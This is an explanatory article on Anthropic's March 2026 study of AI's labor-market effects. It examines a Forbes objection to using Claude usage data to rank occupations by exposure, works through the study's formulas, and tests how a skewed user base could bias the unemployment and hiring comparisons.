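# The Forbes critique of Anthropic's reliance on Claude data in its March 2026 labor study

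## How AI's reach into jobs was measured before March 2026

In March 2026 Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, published a study of AI and employment that relied partly on records of how people use Claude. A Forbes article that month objected that data from one company's product are too narrow to show how AI affects jobs, hiring or wages across the economy. The objection matters because the study used the Claude records to rank occupations and then looked for unemployment among workers near the top of the ranking. A skewed ranking could hide a real effect or suggest that the wrong workers were affected.

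The Forbes critique combines two doubts. The first is that if programmers use Claude far more often than nurses do, a count of Claude conversations is partly a count of programmers. The second is that even a complete record of everyone's AI use would contain no payroll data. Both doubts stem from choices researchers made before 2026 about what to count.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation often treat a job as a bundle of tasks and ask whether a person or a machine does each one. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) trace this task-based approach to papers that the economist David Autor published from 2003 onward, and give debugging code and cutting hair as examples of tasks. A machine that takes over one task does not necessarily shrink the job. Software that does an accountant's arithmetic leaves her more time for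 advice, and lower prices may bring in more clients. Autor argued in 2015 that technology often raises the demand for labor in this way.

The approach requires a list of tasks, which for the United States is usually O\*NET, a database maintained by the Department of Labor. A version from the early 2020s covers 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. For example, acute care nurses set up and monitor invasive equipment such as ventilators and catheters, and online merchants e-mail customers to confirm their orders. O\*NET marks each task as core or supplemental to its occupation. It also groups tasks under about 2,000 broader activities, which leave out much of the detail. Cashing a gambler's check at a casino window and confirming an online order both fall under "execute sales or other financial transactions", although only the first requires a person at a window.

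O\*NET also changes slowly. If AI creates a new kind of work, the database won't yet have a task statement for it, so a measure built on the database will miss it.

### Rating what a language model could do

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) used O\*NET to produce the rating that Anthropic's March 2026 study later adopted. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The paper rated each task by whether a large language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) would let a person finish it in half the time or less, with no loss of quality. A task scores 1 if the model alone, through something like ChatGPT, would do that, 0.5 if it would take additional software built on top of the model, and 0 if even that would not be enough.

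An occupation's score, written β, is then

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

where E1 is the share of its tasks that score 1 and E2 the share that score 0.5, with core tasks counting double. Take an invented job with two core tasks and one supplemental task. Suppose the model alone speeds up the first core task, the second needs extra software, and nothing helps with the supplemental one. Then β is (2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) ÷ 5, or 0.6.

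The weight of 0.5 is a convention that Eloundou and colleagues chose to allow for the investment that extra software requires. They also reported a lower bound that ignores such software and an upper bound that counts it in full. In the human ratings, the average occupation scores 0.14 on the lower bound, 0.30 on β and 0.46 on the upper bound. Much of β therefore reflects judgments about tools that did not yet exist in 2023.

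Eloundou and colleagues labeled a large sample themselves, including the activities that plainly required physical skill, and annotators who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI labeled the rest. Separately, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 rated every pairing of task and occupation using a slightly altered version of the same instructions. GPT-4's β scores matched the human ones about 66% of the time. The annotators knew language models well, but few came from the occupations they were rating, a weakness the authors acknowledged.

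Eloundou and colleagues' best-known result is that about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% in occupations with at least half. Exposure does not measure whether anyone was using AI, so an occupation can have a high β even if nobody in it has ever used a chatbot. A possible time saving becomes real only after a firm buys or builds the software, the rules allow it, and people change their habits. Both the human raters and GPT-4 had trouble rating tasks such as negotiations, where a model might help in theory but only if several people changed how they work, and decisions where a regulation or custom calls for human oversight. Eloundou and colleagues did not forecast when adoption would come.

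### From ratings to records of use

Anthropic launched the Anthropic Economic Index on February 10, 2025, to replace such judgments with records of actual use (Anthropic, 2025). The first paper, by Handa and colleagues, drew its main results from one million conversations on the free and Pro plans of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, from December 16 to 23, 2024. A program called Clio used Claude to read and sort the conversations, and the researchers saw only totals.

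Suppose a user pastes in a Python script for analyzing data, asks for help fixing an error, then returns with the next one. Clio would handle this conversation roughly as follows.

1. A small version of Claude answers yes or no to one question: does the conversation possibly involve an occupational task? This one does.
2. Claude chooses the best match among 12 broad groups of tasks, here the group for information technology. The full list of nearly 20,000 task statements is too long for the model to read at once, which is why the search runs down a tree.
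3. Claude moves to the next level of the tree, which has 474 narrower groups in all, and picks the one for programming and debugging. Below that it settles on a single O\*NET task, such as modifying software to correct errors.
4. Clio adds the conversation to that task's total. It discards any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five user accounts, partly for privacy and partly to reduce noise.
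5. The total passes from tasks to occupations. If O\*NET lists the task under four occupations, each of them receives a quarter of the conversation.
6. In a separate pass, Claude labels the style of use.

That last label has five possible values, which Handa and colleagues group into two kinds. Automated use means handing the task over, either all at once or, as with the Python script, by relaying error messages until it works. Augmentative use means working with the AI to refine a draft, asking it for an explanation, or having it check one's own work. In the first report, 57% of conversations were augmentative and 43% automated. The distinction is imprecise, because a user who asks for a complete memo and then rewrites half of it in a word processor still counts as automated use.

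The six steps do not establish who the user is. The person with the broken script may be a programmer, a biologist or a student, but the conversation is counted under programming occupations in every case. Handa and colleagues make this point about nutrition questions, some of which come from dietitians and others from people planning their own dinner. After the screening step, 23% of the conversations were still not for work.

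Human reviewers checked how 150 conversations had been sorted and accepted the broad group in 95% of cases, the individual task in 86% and the style label in 91%. Those conversations came from users who had submitted feedback, so they may not be typical. Handa and colleagues also repeated the exercise on a different sample by first grouping similar conversations, using several group sizes, and then assigning each group to a task. The lowest Pearson correlation (1 is perfect agreement) between the two sets of results was 0.95 for broad occupational categories, 0.70 for single occupations and 0.47 for single tasks. On two other measures, which compare only rank order, the lowest figures for single tasks were 0.22 and 0.18. The Index is much more reliable on computing work in general than on any one task, but Anthropic's March 2026 study combined the task-level counts with β.

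The finding from the first report that bears most directly on the Forbes objection is the mismatch between Claude's conversations and the US workforce. Anthropic published the comparison with the launch:

| Occupational group | Share of Claude conversations | Share of US workers |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 37.2% | 3.4% |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 10.3% | 1.4% |
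| Office and administrative support | 7.9% | 12.2% |
| Transportation and material moving | 0.3% | 9.1% |

Computer and mathematical work's share of Claude conversations was about eleven times its share of the workforce. Some of that gap probably reflects AI itself, since language models are good at code but cannot do physical work such as driving a truck. Some may reflect Claude's users, who could include a larger share of programmers than another product's users. This second distortion is called platform selection, and one company's logs are not enough to separate it from the first. In February 2025, thirteen months before the Forbes article, Anthropic said that because it advertised Claude as a coding model, it did not present the conversations as a representative sample of AI use.

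The first report also left out business customers. The Index began to cover them in September 2025, through the API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) found in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that in November 2025 computer and mathematical tasks made up 34% of Claude.ai conversations and 46% of API records. Automated use dominated the API, while augmentative use was slightly ahead on Claude.ai, at 52% to 45%. Any measure of AI's reach into an occupation therefore depends on which channels researchers include and how much weight they give each.

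A measure based on Claude usage also depends on the month. On Claude.ai, the share of conversations in which users handed over a whole task rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% by November. Appel and colleagues suggest that new product features, such as file creation and memory between conversations, may have caused some of the reversal. If so, the measure can move when Anthropic changes its software, even if nobody's job changes. The mix of users changes too. Anthropic (2026) reported that personal use grew from 35% to 42% of Claude.ai conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, as a wave of sign-ups brought in more casual users.

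The Claude logs contain the task, the style of use and the channel, and later reports added estimates of each conversation's purpose and whether Claude succeeded. The logs do not include the user's employer or pay, whether that employer is hiring, or any work the user does with ChatGPT or other products. The first report charted Claude use against wages, but it used the median wage for each occupation from O\*NET data, so a change in the users' own pay would not have altered the chart. The researchers also could not see whether or how people used Claude's answers outside the chat window.

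### Exposure and what happens to workers

Exposure, displacement, employment, hiring and wages are different things, and a hypothetical call center can illustrate the differences. It has 100 staff, and in an ordinary year 20 leave and 20 replacements join.

Exposure is the extent to which AI could do, or already does, the tasks in these people's jobs. If a model can draft half of the replies to customers, the staff are heavily exposed, though all 100 may still have their jobs. Eloundou and colleagues define exposure without distinguishing whether AI assists or replaces the worker. Displacement occurs when a person loses work to AI, and in the clearest case her job too. Employment is the number of people with jobs, here 100. Hiring is the number of new people who join, here 20 a year. Wages are what the staff earn.

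If 20 of a call center's 100 workers leave in a year and the manager responds to AI by hiring only 10 replacements, employment falls to 90, though nobody has lost a job to a machine and the remaining workers may earn the same as before. The unemployment rate might not change either, because it counts only people without work who are looking for it, and some of the 10 who were never hired may have found other jobs or stayed in college. If the manager instead kept the staff at 100 and stopped giving raises, Claude's logs for the call center could be identical.

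Research since 2025 has found that layoffs, hiring and pay do not always change together. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who described few layoffs but reduced hiring. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied US payroll records and found that employment had adjusted to AI much more than pay had.

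## Anthropic's study of March 5, 2026

*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) combined the 2023 ratings of what a language model could do with Anthropic's records of what people do with Claude. Massenkoff and McCrory, both economists at Anthropic, wanted to set up a method before AI had changed employment much, then rerun it periodically to catch trouble early. COVID-19 raised unemployment so suddenly that the cause was clear without advanced statistics. The two economists thought AI might affect employment more slowly, as the internet and trade with China did, so a recession or a change in trade policy could hide its effects or be mistaken for them.

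Economists often handle this problem by comparing jobs that are heavily exposed to AI with jobs that are not. A recession should hurt both groups, so a gap that opens between them may point to AI. The comparison requires ranking jobs by exposure, and the study's main contribution is a new score for doing so, called observed exposure. Massenkoff and McCrory designed it to identify which tasks, among those a language model could speed up, people are already automating at work.

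### The observed exposure formula

The calculation starts with single tasks and ends with whole occupations. Massenkoff and McCrory leave the mathematics to an appendix. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, set it out in their comparison of seven exposure measures. Each task gets a score c:

c = 0 if β is below 0.5, or if the task makes up less than 0.0025% of Claude traffic

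c = 0.5 + 0.5 × a in all other cases

Here a is the automated share of the task's Claude use, from 0 to 1. An occupation's observed exposure is the average of its task scores, in which each task counts according to the time workers spend on it:

Observed exposure = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

The weights w are fractions of working time and add up to 1.

**The β condition.** β is the 2023 rating of whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. A task rated 0 gets a score of zero, however often people use Claude for it. Steele and Cruz put about 44% of tasks in this group. For the remaining tasks, β has no further effect on the score, so a task rated 0.5 because it needs extra software can score as high as a task rated 1. The condition excludes very little actual use, since tasks rated 0 accounted for only 3% of Claude usage in the four earlier Economic Index reports, while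 tasks rated 1 accounted for 68%. But it makes the score partly a rating of what is possible. Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, a comparison of AI exposure with working conditions, calls the score a hybrid measure.

Massenkoff and McCrory took their usage data from the Economic Index for August and November 2025, which covers both Claude.ai and the API. They counted only work-related use, and where O\*NET lists several nearly identical tasks, they split the count among them. Steele and Cruz give the usage threshold as 100 queries, which implies a pool of about four million queries.

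A task needs at least 100 queries to score above zero, and queries beyond that don't raise its score if the automated share stays the same. In the August data, Steele and Cruz found no queries for about 85% of O\*NET tasks, while the 643 most-used tasks averaged 1,829 queries each.

That last feature bears directly on the worry about programmers. Anthropic's first measure, from 2025, gave each occupation its share of Claude conversations, so a crowd of programmers raised the programmers' score directly. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, list some of those older scores. Computer programmers had 6.16% of Claude use and data entry keyers 0.02%, a difference of about 300 times. In the March 2026 study, programmers score 75% and data entry keyers 67%. Newer data and the addition of the API account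 for some of the change, but the formula also stopped rewarding sheer volume. (In a later test of the measure, Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, used a rebuilt version that weights β by conversation shares, so volume counts again there.)

Claude's user base still affects which tasks meet the threshold. If few people in an occupation use Claude, the occupation's tasks can fall short of 100 queries even if its workers do them with ChatGPT every day. And because the threshold is a share of traffic, a surge of coding conversations could push a rarer task below it even if the number of people using Claude for that task stayed the same.

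Massenkoff and McCrory give automated use of Claude more weight than collaborative use. A task scores 0.5 if people only work through it together with Claude, 1 if they always hand it over completely, and 0.75 if the two are evenly mixed. They also count API use as raising a job's exposure. They chose these features because they thought automated use better predicted effects on jobs, and they describe the size of the extra weight as a judgment call.

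The study averages exposure over a job's tasks, weighted by the time each takes. A task that fills half the working week counts five times as much as one that fills a tenth of it. The weighting keeps a heavily automated but minor task from making a whole job look exposed. Steele and Cruz report that Massenkoff and McCrory found the time weights made little difference to their estimates.

### A worked example

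Take an invented job, a clerk in a rental office, with four tasks. All the figures are made up.

| Task | Share of time | β | Work-related Claude queries | Automated share | Task score | Added to job score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter rent payments in the accounts | 40% | 0.5 | 2,000 | 80% | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Write to tenants | 25% | 1 | 600 | 20% | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Summarize leases for the owner | 20% | 1 | 60 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
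| Show apartments to visitors | 15% | 0 | 150 | 10% | 0 | 0 |

The clerk's observed exposure is 0.36 + 0.15, or 0.51. Lease summaries add nothing because 60 queries are too few, although a model can write them and some people already ask Claude to. Showing apartments also adds nothing because it fails the β condition, although it has enough queries, perhaps from people who wanted tips.

If 40 more queries about leases arrive and the automated share stays at 50%, the task's score rises from 0 to 0.75 and the job's score rises from 0.51 to 0.66. Those 40 queries, out of four million, move the occupation far up the ranking, even though the clerk herself may never have used Claude. A real occupation usually has more than four tasks, so a single task seldom changes the job's score this much.

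The 0.90 for rent payments is based only on how people used Claude when they used it, and the calculation leaves out payments that clerks typed in without Claude. A score of 0.51 therefore doesn't mean that Claude does half of the clerk's work. The formula doesn't support Steele and Cruz's suggestion to read a task's score as the fraction of the task that Claude was handling in late 2025.

### Which data enter where

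The study drew on several sources, and only one of them is limited to Claude's users.

| What the study needed | Source | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks in each job | O\*NET | About 800 US occupations |
| Which tasks a model could speed up | β ratings from 2023 | O\*NET tasks |
| Which tasks people use AI for | Claude.ai and API records | Claude's users |
| Unemployment and new jobs | Current Population Survey (CPS) | US households |
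| Expected job growth from 2024 to 2034 | Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projections | Every US occupation |

The first three rows produce the exposure score, and the last two supply the outcomes. Claude's records help determine which occupations count as exposed but are not used to measure unemployment in those occupations. For that, Massenkoff and McCrory used the CPS, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. Its respondents include people who use ChatGPT and people who use no AI at all. Unemployed respondents name their previous job, so the researchers could assign each of them that occupation's exposure score.

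The unemployment figure for customer service representatives therefore covers the whole country, regardless of Claude's market share. But a skewed user base can still put the wrong occupations in the exposed group or leave affected ones out. Suppose AI has raised unemployment by 2 percentage points in the jobs it affects, and only half of the workers in the exposed group hold such jobs. The group's unemployment rate then rises by 1 point. If a quarter of the workers in the comparison group also hold affected jobs, its rate rises by half a point. The gap between the groups then grows by only half a point, a quarter of the actual effect, even though every unemployment figure is correct.

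### Which jobs came out as exposed

In computer and mathematical occupations, the average β was 94% and observed exposure was 33%. Office and administrative work had an average β of 90%. Massenkoff and McCrory concluded that AI was far from reaching its theoretical capability.

The gap is real but hard to interpret, because the two percentages give partial weight to different things. β counts tasks that need extra software at half weight, while observed exposure does so for tasks that people do together with Claude. A score of 33% could mean that a third of working time goes to tasks people hand over completely, or that two-thirds goes to tasks people always do together with Claude. Massenkoff and McCrory oversimplify their measure when they write that Claude covers 33% of all tasks in the category.

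Massenkoff and McCrory suggest that use might lag behind capability because the model isn't good enough, the law prevents it, the task depends on particular software, or a person has to check the result. Their example is authorizing drug refills and sending prescription information to pharmacies. The 2023 study rated this task 1, and they agree that a language model could speed it up, but they never saw Claude doing it. They don't mention the possibility that people do such work with another company's AI. In Claude's records, a task that people have automated elsewhere looks the same as one that nobody has automated.

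Computer programmers ranked first, at 75%, which Massenkoff and McCrory link to Claude's heavy use for coding. Customer service representatives came second, in large part because companies were increasingly using the API for the job's main tasks. Their high rank suggests that the results reflect more than Claude's use for coding. Data entry keyers scored 67%, mostly because people had automated the job's central task of reading documents and entering their contents. Financial analysts were also among the most exposed.

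Thirty percent of US workers were in occupations that scored zero, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics, lifeguards, bartenders and dishwashers. A zero means that the occupation's tasks appeared too rarely in Claude's records to reach the threshold. The score is probably accurate for dishwashers, but it is less reliable for desk jobs whose workers prefer another AI product.

Massenkoff and McCrory checked the scores against the BLS projections of employment in every occupation from 2024 to 2034. In a regression weighted by employment, projected growth over the decade was 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of additional observed exposure. β alone had no such relationship with the projections.

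Massenkoff and McCrory regard this as some validation, since BLS analysts made their forecasts independently, but they call the relationship slight. Because the BLS projections are forecasts, the result shows that two assessments of the future partly agree, which can happen even if no jobs have disappeared. Earlier in the study, Massenkoff and McCrory observe that the government's past forecasts got the direction right but predicted little more than a straight-line extension of past trends would have.

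### Unemployment since ChatGPT

Massenkoff and McCrory made unemployment their main outcome because an unemployed person wants work and can't find it, which is a direct sign of harm. A fall in job advertisements is harder to interpret, since openings in a related occupation may offset it. They argue that most harmful effects of AI on work should include a period in which displaced people are looking for other work.

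They then had to decide how much exposure should be enough to affect a worker. Economic theory gives conflicting answers. A 2025 paper by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb uses the "O-ring" model of a job, in which all the tasks depend on one another, so employment might not change until AI had reached every task. Menaka Hampole and colleagues argued in the same year that higher average exposure lowers the demand for workers, but that the effect can shrink if the exposure falls on only a few tasks. Massenkoff and McCrory compared the quarter of workers with the highest exposure to the 30% who had none, assuming that the most exposed would feel any effect first.

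Their method, called difference-in-differences, measures how the gap between two groups changes. In symbols, the estimate is

(U₁ after − U₁ before) − (U₀ after − U₀ before)

where U₁ is the unemployment rate of the most exposed workers, U₀ is the rate of workers with zero exposure, and the dividing line is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If unemployment rose from 3.0% to 3.4% in the exposed group and from 5.0% to 5.3% in the other (invented figures), the estimate would be 0.1 points. Subtracting the second change removes whatever affected both groups equally, such as a general slowdown.

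Unemployment may have risen slightly more among the most exposed workers than among the others, but the estimated difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that the smallest effect their method could detect was roughly 1 percentage point. The exposed group's unemployment rate was about 3%, so it could have risen by almost a third, relative to the other group's, without a clear signal. A 1-point rise in a quarter of the workforce would add only about a quarter of a point to the national rate. They write in their discussion that they find "no impact" on unemployment, but "no large impact" would fit the numbers better.

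The method would have detected mass job losses among exposed workers. If every worker in the top 10% of exposure lost their job, unemployment in the most exposed quarter would rise from 3% to 43%, and the national rate from 4% to 13%. Massenkoff and McCrory also consider a "Great Recession for white-collar workers". US unemployment doubled from 5% to 10% in the recession of 2007 to 2009. A doubling in the exposed group, from 3% to 6%, would be well above the method's detection limit. No increase of that size had happened by early 2026.

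The top quarter is a broad group, though. When Hyman and colleagues sorted California's unemployment insurance claims by the March 2026 scores, the top quarter began at 0.096. The cutoff among US workers may differ, but an "exposed" group defined this way can include people in jobs that score around 10% as well as programmers, who score 75%. Massenkoff and McCrory themselves ask whether anyone should expect employment to change when AI covers only 10% of a job. If AI had put only the most exposed people out of work, the rest of the group could have diluted the measured effect.

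Massenkoff and McCrory partly answered this concern by trying several cutoffs for the exposed group, from the upper half of workers to the top 5%. At every cutoff, the effect on unemployment was flat or negative, where negative means that exposed workers did relatively better. They also replaced the CPS answers with Labor Department data on people claiming unemployment insurance and again found no clear effect. These checks make it less likely that the result depends on one cutoff or one survey. But all the checks use the same exposure scores, so an error in the ranking would affect each of them.

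Another weakness of the comparison is its assumption that unemployment in the two groups would have moved in parallel without AI. The groups are very different, and during the pandemic unemployment rose much more among the less exposed workers, who more often had to work in person. The two rates have followed largely similar paths since then, which makes the assumption more plausible for recent years but doesn't prove it.

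Some effects of AI would cancel out of the estimate. If unemployment rose equally in both groups, Massenkoff and McCrory would not attribute the rise to AI, because AI still leaves many tasks untouched. But AI could also raise unemployment in the zero-exposure group indirectly. If a customer service agent laid off because of AI takes a bar job, the person who would otherwise have had that job is out of work and may belong to the zero-exposure group, in which case the gap between the groups narrows.

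### Hiring of young workers

Unemployment among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations was flat too. Massenkoff and McCrory looked further because slower hiring can leave this figure unchanged, as in the call center example. Many people that age are also looking for their first job, so the CPS has no previous occupation on record for them.

The CPS interviews the same people in successive months, so it can show when someone reports a job they did not have the month before. Massenkoff and McCrory calculated the percentage of 22- to 25-year-olds who started a new job each month, separately for the most exposed occupations and for those with zero exposure. Apart from large swings in 2020 and 2021, the two rates stayed close until 2024, when they began to diverge. The rate for unexposed occupations stayed at about 2% a month, while the rate for the most exposed occupations fell by about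 half a percentage point.

The rate of job starts in exposed occupations, averaged over the whole period since ChatGPT's release, was 14% below its 2022 level. This is a relative drop, so if 50 young people in a city had started exposed jobs each month in 2022, an average of 43 would have done so each month afterwards. The average includes 2023, before the lines had visibly separated.

Massenkoff and McCrory describe the result as "just barely statistically significant", so chance remains a serious possibility. The result is more credible because they took the age range of 22 to 25 from an earlier Stanford study of payroll records, which had found falling employment in the same group, rather than searching age groups for a striking number. The lack of a similar drop among workers over 25 also supports it, since that is the pattern one would expect if firms were cutting back on beginners.

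Even if the decline is real, AI may not have caused it, and it may not have hurt anyone. The young people who were not hired may have stayed in their existing jobs, found work in other occupations or gone back to school. People also make mistakes when they report job changes in surveys, as Massenkoff and McCrory point out.

The chart of these job starts first appeared with the labels for the most exposed and zero-exposure groups reversed. Anthropic corrected it on March 8, three days after publication, according to the technology news site TechInformed. The original chart implied that hiring had slowed for young cooks and bartenders and held steady for young programmers. The study's text described the direction correctly from the start. Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026), published on March 5, quotes the study as finding "suggestive evidence" of slower hiring of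 young workers in exposed occupations.

### Pay

Massenkoff and McCrory report that the most exposed quarter of workers earned 47% more on average than workers with zero exposure. The figure comes from CPS data for August to October 2022, the last three months before ChatGPT's release, so it describes who already held these jobs rather than an effect of AI. They did not test whether AI had changed anyone's wages.

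The exposed workers were also 16 percentage points more likely than the unexposed workers to be women and almost twice as likely to be Asian, and 17.4% of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed. If AI does displace workers in these occupations, many of them will be well paid and well educated.

### What the authors say about the method's limits

Massenkoff and McCrory write at the outset that their approach will not capture every way AI could reshape the labor market. They call the study a first step and plan to repeat it as new data come in. They also suggest following recent graduates whose degrees prepare them for exposed occupations, since the hiring result concerns people starting their careers.

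They say the β ratings could be updated insofar as they depend on what models could do in early 2023. The 2023 raters were told to imagine a model that could take in at most 2,000 words at a time and had no access to recent facts. By the time of the study, Claude might have easily done a task that such a model could not have sped up, but the task would still be rated 0. This probably has little effect on the results, because little of Claude's use involves tasks rated 0.

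Massenkoff and McCrory concede that "there are judgment calls involved at every step" of constructing the score. The ones they list are how to enter β, how much use counts as significant, how to treat rare tasks that closely resemble popular ones, and how much more weight to give automated use. They recalculated the scores under many different choices and compared the resulting rankings of jobs. The rank correlations, which equal 1 when two lists are in the same order, were "exceedingly high". Steele and Cruz add, however, that Massenkoff and McCrory found the scores somewhat sensitive to whether they used detailed tasks or broader groups of activities.

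This check covers the processing of Claude's records, but none of the listed questions is about how the ranking would look with ChatGPT's or Microsoft's records instead. It therefore doesn't test the choice of Claude, and two rankings built from the same conversations can share the same bias even if they agree almost perfectly.

In the main text, Massenkoff and McCrory state that their coverage figures reflect use on Anthropic's own platforms, and they mention Claude's popularity for coding when they explain the programmers' score. They do not compare Claude's users with the US workforce or estimate how a different mix of users would change the results. In its announcement of a tool for querying the Economic Index, Anthropic cautions more directly that the Index describes patterns in Claude usage, not the labor market as a whole. In a footnote to the March study, Massenkoff and McCrory write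 that their scores "can readily incorporate other usage data" and that they intend to apply the method to new settings.

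## The objection in Forbes and similar criticism in March 2026

Searches have not found the Forbes article, so its title, author and exact date remain unconfirmed, as does whether the author was a staff writer or an outside contributor. On March 6, Angelo (2026) reported on the study in Fortune, a different magazine, and presented the findings as a warning about how much human work AI could make obsolete.

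In general terms, the objection runs as follows.

1. Observed exposure rests on records of Claude use.
2. Claude is one AI product among many.
3. The score therefore misses AI use that takes place in other products.
4. So the study cannot show how AI affects jobs, hiring or wages across the economy.

Claude does have competitors, but the rest of the argument needs qualification. The study did not rely only on Claude's records, and missing some AI use does not always distort a ranking.

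### How much of the score comes from Claude

The study uses more than Claude data. Its score has two other inputs, as The Decoder explained, and the employment outcomes come from a national survey.

Still, the score depends on Claude more than a list of three inputs would indicate. Once a task meets the β condition, Claude's records alone determine whether it scores 0, 0.5, 1 or something in between.

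This matters most among desk jobs. If every task in two office jobs meets the β condition and takes the same share of the week, any difference between their scores comes entirely from what people did with Claude. β explains much of the difference between office workers and dishwashers, since no company's language model is much help with washing dishes. The study's unemployment test compares the two ends of the ranking, so it is somewhat protected from the quirks of Claude's user base, but a comparison of paralegals with bookkeepers has almost no such protection.

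### What one product leaves out

The score depends on each task's share of Claude traffic and on how often people hand the task over completely. If Claude had twice as many users and the new ones used it in the same way, every score would stay the same. Relying on data from one product among many is therefore not a flaw in itself, just as a poll of a thousand voters can represent a country of millions.

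The objection therefore also assumes that people use other products for different tasks or in a different way. The large share of computer work in Claude's conversations is a good reason to think they do. SmarterX, an AI education company, published a similar reservation from Paul Roetzer, who called the usage data imperfect because Claude had been mostly a coding tool until recently.

An invented example shows what this can do to a score. Suppose that summarizing witness statements makes up 0.001% of Claude traffic, below the study's threshold of 0.0025%. The task scores zero. Suppose also that a rival chatbot has four times Claude's traffic and that the same task makes up 0.01% of it. In the two sets of records together, the task's share is

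(1 × 0.001% + 4 × 0.01%) ÷ 5 = 0.0082%

which is well above the threshold. If people hand the task over completely 40% of the time, its score becomes 0.7. For a paralegal who spends 30% of her week on such summaries, the job's score rises by 0.21. In California's unemployment claims, 0.096 was enough to put a job in the most exposed quarter, so this one task would take the paralegal there by itself.

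Adding another company's records could lower a score too. For example, a database task might make up 0.004% of Claude traffic but never be brought to the rival chatbot. It would pass the threshold in Claude's records, but its share of the combined records might be only 0.0008%, so it would drop to zero unless the researchers also lowered the threshold. Records from more products would raise some occupations' scores and lower others, so the objection doesn't show that the study understates AI's reach everywhere.

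"Claude use" also extends beyond the chat product, since the API records can include work by people who have never opened Claude.ai and may not know which model they are using. The records exclude tools that run on another company's model. A profession could use AI mainly through such a tool, like an office assistant built into a word processor, and none of that use would count toward the profession's score.

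Roetzer expected Claude's data to become more representative as its use broadened. That would improve the ranking but make changes in it over time harder to interpret. A bookkeeping task could pass the threshold because bookkeepers had switched to Claude from a competitor, even if the number of bookkeepers using AI had not changed. Anyone repeating the March study would need to distinguish such switching from growth in AI use.

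### What a skewed ranking does to the unemployment comparison

Massenkoff and McCrory looked for a gap opening between the unemployment rates of two groups, so the damage from a skewed ranking depends on who ends up in each. Let d be the rise in unemployment that AI causes in the jobs it affects, in percentage points. Let p be the share of the exposed group who hold affected jobs, and q the share of the comparison group who do. If everything else moves unemployment equally in both groups, the exposed group's rate rises by d × p because of AI and the comparison group's by d × q. The study then measures

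gap = d × p − d × q = d × (p − q)

With perfect sorting, p is 1, q is 0 and the gap equals the true effect. If AI raises unemployment by 2 points in affected jobs, and a quarter of the comparison group hold jobs that AI has affected through products other than Claude, the gap is 2 × (1 − 0.25), or 1.5 points. The table gives this case and some others, all with invented figures.

| True effect in affected jobs | Affected share of exposed group | Affected share of comparison group | Measured gap |
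|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 100% | 0% | 2 points |
| 2 points | 100% | 25% | 1.5 points |
| 1.2 points | 100% | 25% | 0.9 points |
| 2 points | 20% | 30% | −0.2 points |

The study could detect a difference of roughly 1 point, so the researchers would still have seen a gap of 1.5 points, but they would have underestimated the effect by a quarter. Good sorting would also have revealed a true effect of 1.2 points, but with a quarter of the comparison group affected, it shrinks to 0.9 points and may go undetected. In the last row, the sorting is so poor that exposed workers appear to have done slightly better than the others, although AI has put people in both groups out of work.

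The Forbes objection is serious because the study's headline result was the absence of a clear effect. One would expect that result if AI had done little to unemployment, but also if the study had divided workers into groups badly and AI had done some harm in both.

In the bad case, a quarter of the comparison group is affected, but that share is probably too high. ChatGPT seems unlikely to have put many cooks or bartenders out of work when Claude had not. The study's design also gives some protection, because about 45% of workers belong to neither group. A desk job that is underrated in Claude's records needs only one task above the threshold to stay out of the zero group. It will usually land in the middle, where it is left out of the comparison and so doesn't distort it.

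If affected paralegals drop into the middle and less affected workers take their place in the top quarter, p falls, which shrinks the gap. Readers would also learn nothing from the study about the paralegals themselves.

In the study's favor, the formula gives a gap of 0 when AI has no effect (d = 0), however badly the ranking sorts people. Poor sorting alone can shrink, hide or reverse a real effect, but it cannot produce a false one. That would require a second cause affecting the same workers. For example, Claude's popularity with programmers might fill the exposed group with software jobs, and technology firms might then cut back on hiring because they had taken on too many people during the pandemic. The exposed group would fall behind, and the difference might be wrongly attributed to AI. This possibility matters more for Massenkoff and McCrory's tentative finding of a decline among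 workers aged 22 to 25 than for the flat unemployment figures.

### Whether Claude can rank jobs correctly anyway

A defender of the study could answer that the unemployment test only requires occupations to be ranked in the right order. For example, records from every AI product might give customer service representatives a score of 60%, paralegals 40% and roofers 0%, while Claude's records alone might give them 45%, 15% and 0%. Claude's scores for the two desk jobs would be too low, but the order would be right, and comparing the top occupations with the bottom ones would work almost as well.

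Some outside evidence supports this reply. The Decoder pointed out that Microsoft had studied 200,000 conversations with its Copilot assistant and had also found knowledge workers and customer service workers among the most exposed. Because Microsoft and Anthropic have different customers, this agreement makes it less likely that Claude's popularity with programmers produced the whole ranking.

However, the agreement concerns broad kinds of work and is strongest for the occupations at the top of the list. The cutoff for the exposed group is much lower, among occupations whose scores may be around 10%, where a single task can change whether a job is included. Data from the two products could show that customer service is highly exposed but give different results for dozens of occupations near the cutoff. Both products are also AI assistants that people mostly use at a desk, so their data would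 reveal little about AI inside specialized equipment. The reply holds for the contrast between desk work and manual work but is weaker for finer comparisons.

### The chart of capability and use

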